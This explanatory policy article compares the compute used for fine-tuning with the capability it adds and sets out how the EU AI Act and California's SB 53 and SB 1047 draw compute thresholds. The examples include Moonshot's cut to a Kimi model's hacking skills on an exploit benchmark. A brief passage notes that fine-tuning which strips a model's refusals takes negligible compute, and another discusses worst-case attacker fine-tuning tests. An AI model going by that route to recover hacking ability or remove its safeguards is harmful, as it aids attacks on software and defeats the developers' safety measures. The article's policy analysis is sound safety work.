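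Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The version with security data scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and removing that data lowered its score by only 9.5 points. The other 47.7 points presumably came mostly from better general coding and more practice with long tasks. The effect of the security data looks larger when measured by failures, since removing it doubled them from 9.5% to 19% of the tasks.

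Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful to ordinary programmers. That may be why removing the data had so much less effect here than in biology. Moonshot also removed the material only from the later stages of training. K3's general pretraining presumably included plenty of text on computer security, and fine-tuning could elicit what the model learned from it. For an open model, the size of the drop matters less than how little compute someone would need to recover the missing 9.5 points, which this comparison doesn't measure.

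According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend the frontier of hacking ability. Like OpenAI's comparison, this standard is relative to other models, so it allows the released model to get better at hacking as long as rival models do too.

### How laws count the extra compute

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) explain which developers it covers. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or certain other media. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too, with legal duties of its own. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According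 to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes that it does when

compute of the modification ÷ training compute of the original model > 1/3

The new provider's duties cover only the modification (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). The rule doesn't apply to the original developer, whose own fine-tuning counts as part of the same model.

This ratio is the compute share, so one can apply the rule to the earlier cases as if an outside company had done the training. If that company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a fixed line instead. The line is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²², for other general-purpose models. The last column uses the lower line:

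| Model | Compute share | Extra compute (FLOP) | Above one third? | Above 3.3 × 10²² FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B | 33% | 7 × 10²¹ | exactly one third | no |
| Minerva 8B | 21% | 8.5 × 10²¹ | no | no |
| Minerva 62B | 14% | 4.1 × 10²² | no | yes |
| Minerva 540B | 3.3% | 8.4 × 10²² | no | yes |
| LIMA | 0.0008% | 4 × 10¹⁸ | no | no |

Only Codex and the largest Code Llama reach the one-third threshold. Code Llama, at 50%, would clearly exceed it, but Codex would not, because the rule requires more than a third. Codex's base model also took only about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, too little to count as general-purpose. Under the fixed threshold, the two larger Minerva models would qualify but Codex would not. The same fine-tuning can therefore have a different legal status depending on whether the original developer published the base model's training compute.

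LIMA is far below both lines. Someone would have to repeat its fine-tuning about 42,000 times to reach a third of LLaMA's pretraining compute.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, further training at Minerva 8B's share of pretraining compute (21%) would bring the total to 1.09 × 10²⁶ and make it a frontier model under the law. Fine-tuning at LIMA's share would add less than 10²¹ operations and leave the model below the threshold.

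Counting total training compute matters most for developers who now use a lot of it for reinforcement learning. A company might use 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and as many again for reinforcement learning. The law would not cover its model if only pretraining counted.

The law is less clear about an outside company that slightly modifies a model already above the 10²⁶ threshold. The model's total training compute stays above the threshold however little the company adds. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as regulating developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. Whether fine-tuning on a few hundred examples counts as training one is open to interpretation.

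An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. The threshold was 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. This is 30% of the original compute for a model just above 10²⁶ operations, close to the European threshold, but only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

### The case for compute thresholds and the case against

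Compute is easy to count, and a Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the threshold for general-purpose models is a fairly straightforward criterion that companies should find easy to assess. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once it has a model. Few organisations can afford the largest training runs, so a threshold applies to a small group with the money to comply. Total compute is also a reasonable first guide to how broadly capable a model is, because extra pretraining tends to improve many abilities at once.

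The one-third threshold also spares the many companies that adapt a model for their own customers from duties written for companies that train general models. Without it, a clinic that fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand records would take on those duties.

The objection is that the compute used for fine-tuning is only loosely related to its effect. Davidson and colleagues warn that a system for monitoring large training runs would miss enhancements that take little compute and that many more people can make. The one-third threshold is meant to indicate a significant change in capability, but Minerva's smallest model stayed below it and still improved on MATH by as much as if its pretraining compute had been increased more than 67-fold. Many medical models, by contrast, gained nothing measurable from their extra training. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals may change what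 people can do with it far more than either kind of training, while using a negligible share of the compute.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this, because catching a run the size of LIMA's would require a threshold below 0.001%, which would also cover a great many harmless projects. A threshold on the original model is more useful for deciding which developers must test for dangerous abilities, as long as those tests include the kind of fine-tuning an attacker might do, as the worst-case test of gpt-oss did. Davidson and colleagues propose extending regulation beyond training to later enhancements and to how companies deploy models.

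Fixed thresholds also become outdated as training budgets grow and methods improve. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and report any recommended changes to the legislature, but the department cannot make those changes itself. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, this annual report replaced a proposal to let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.
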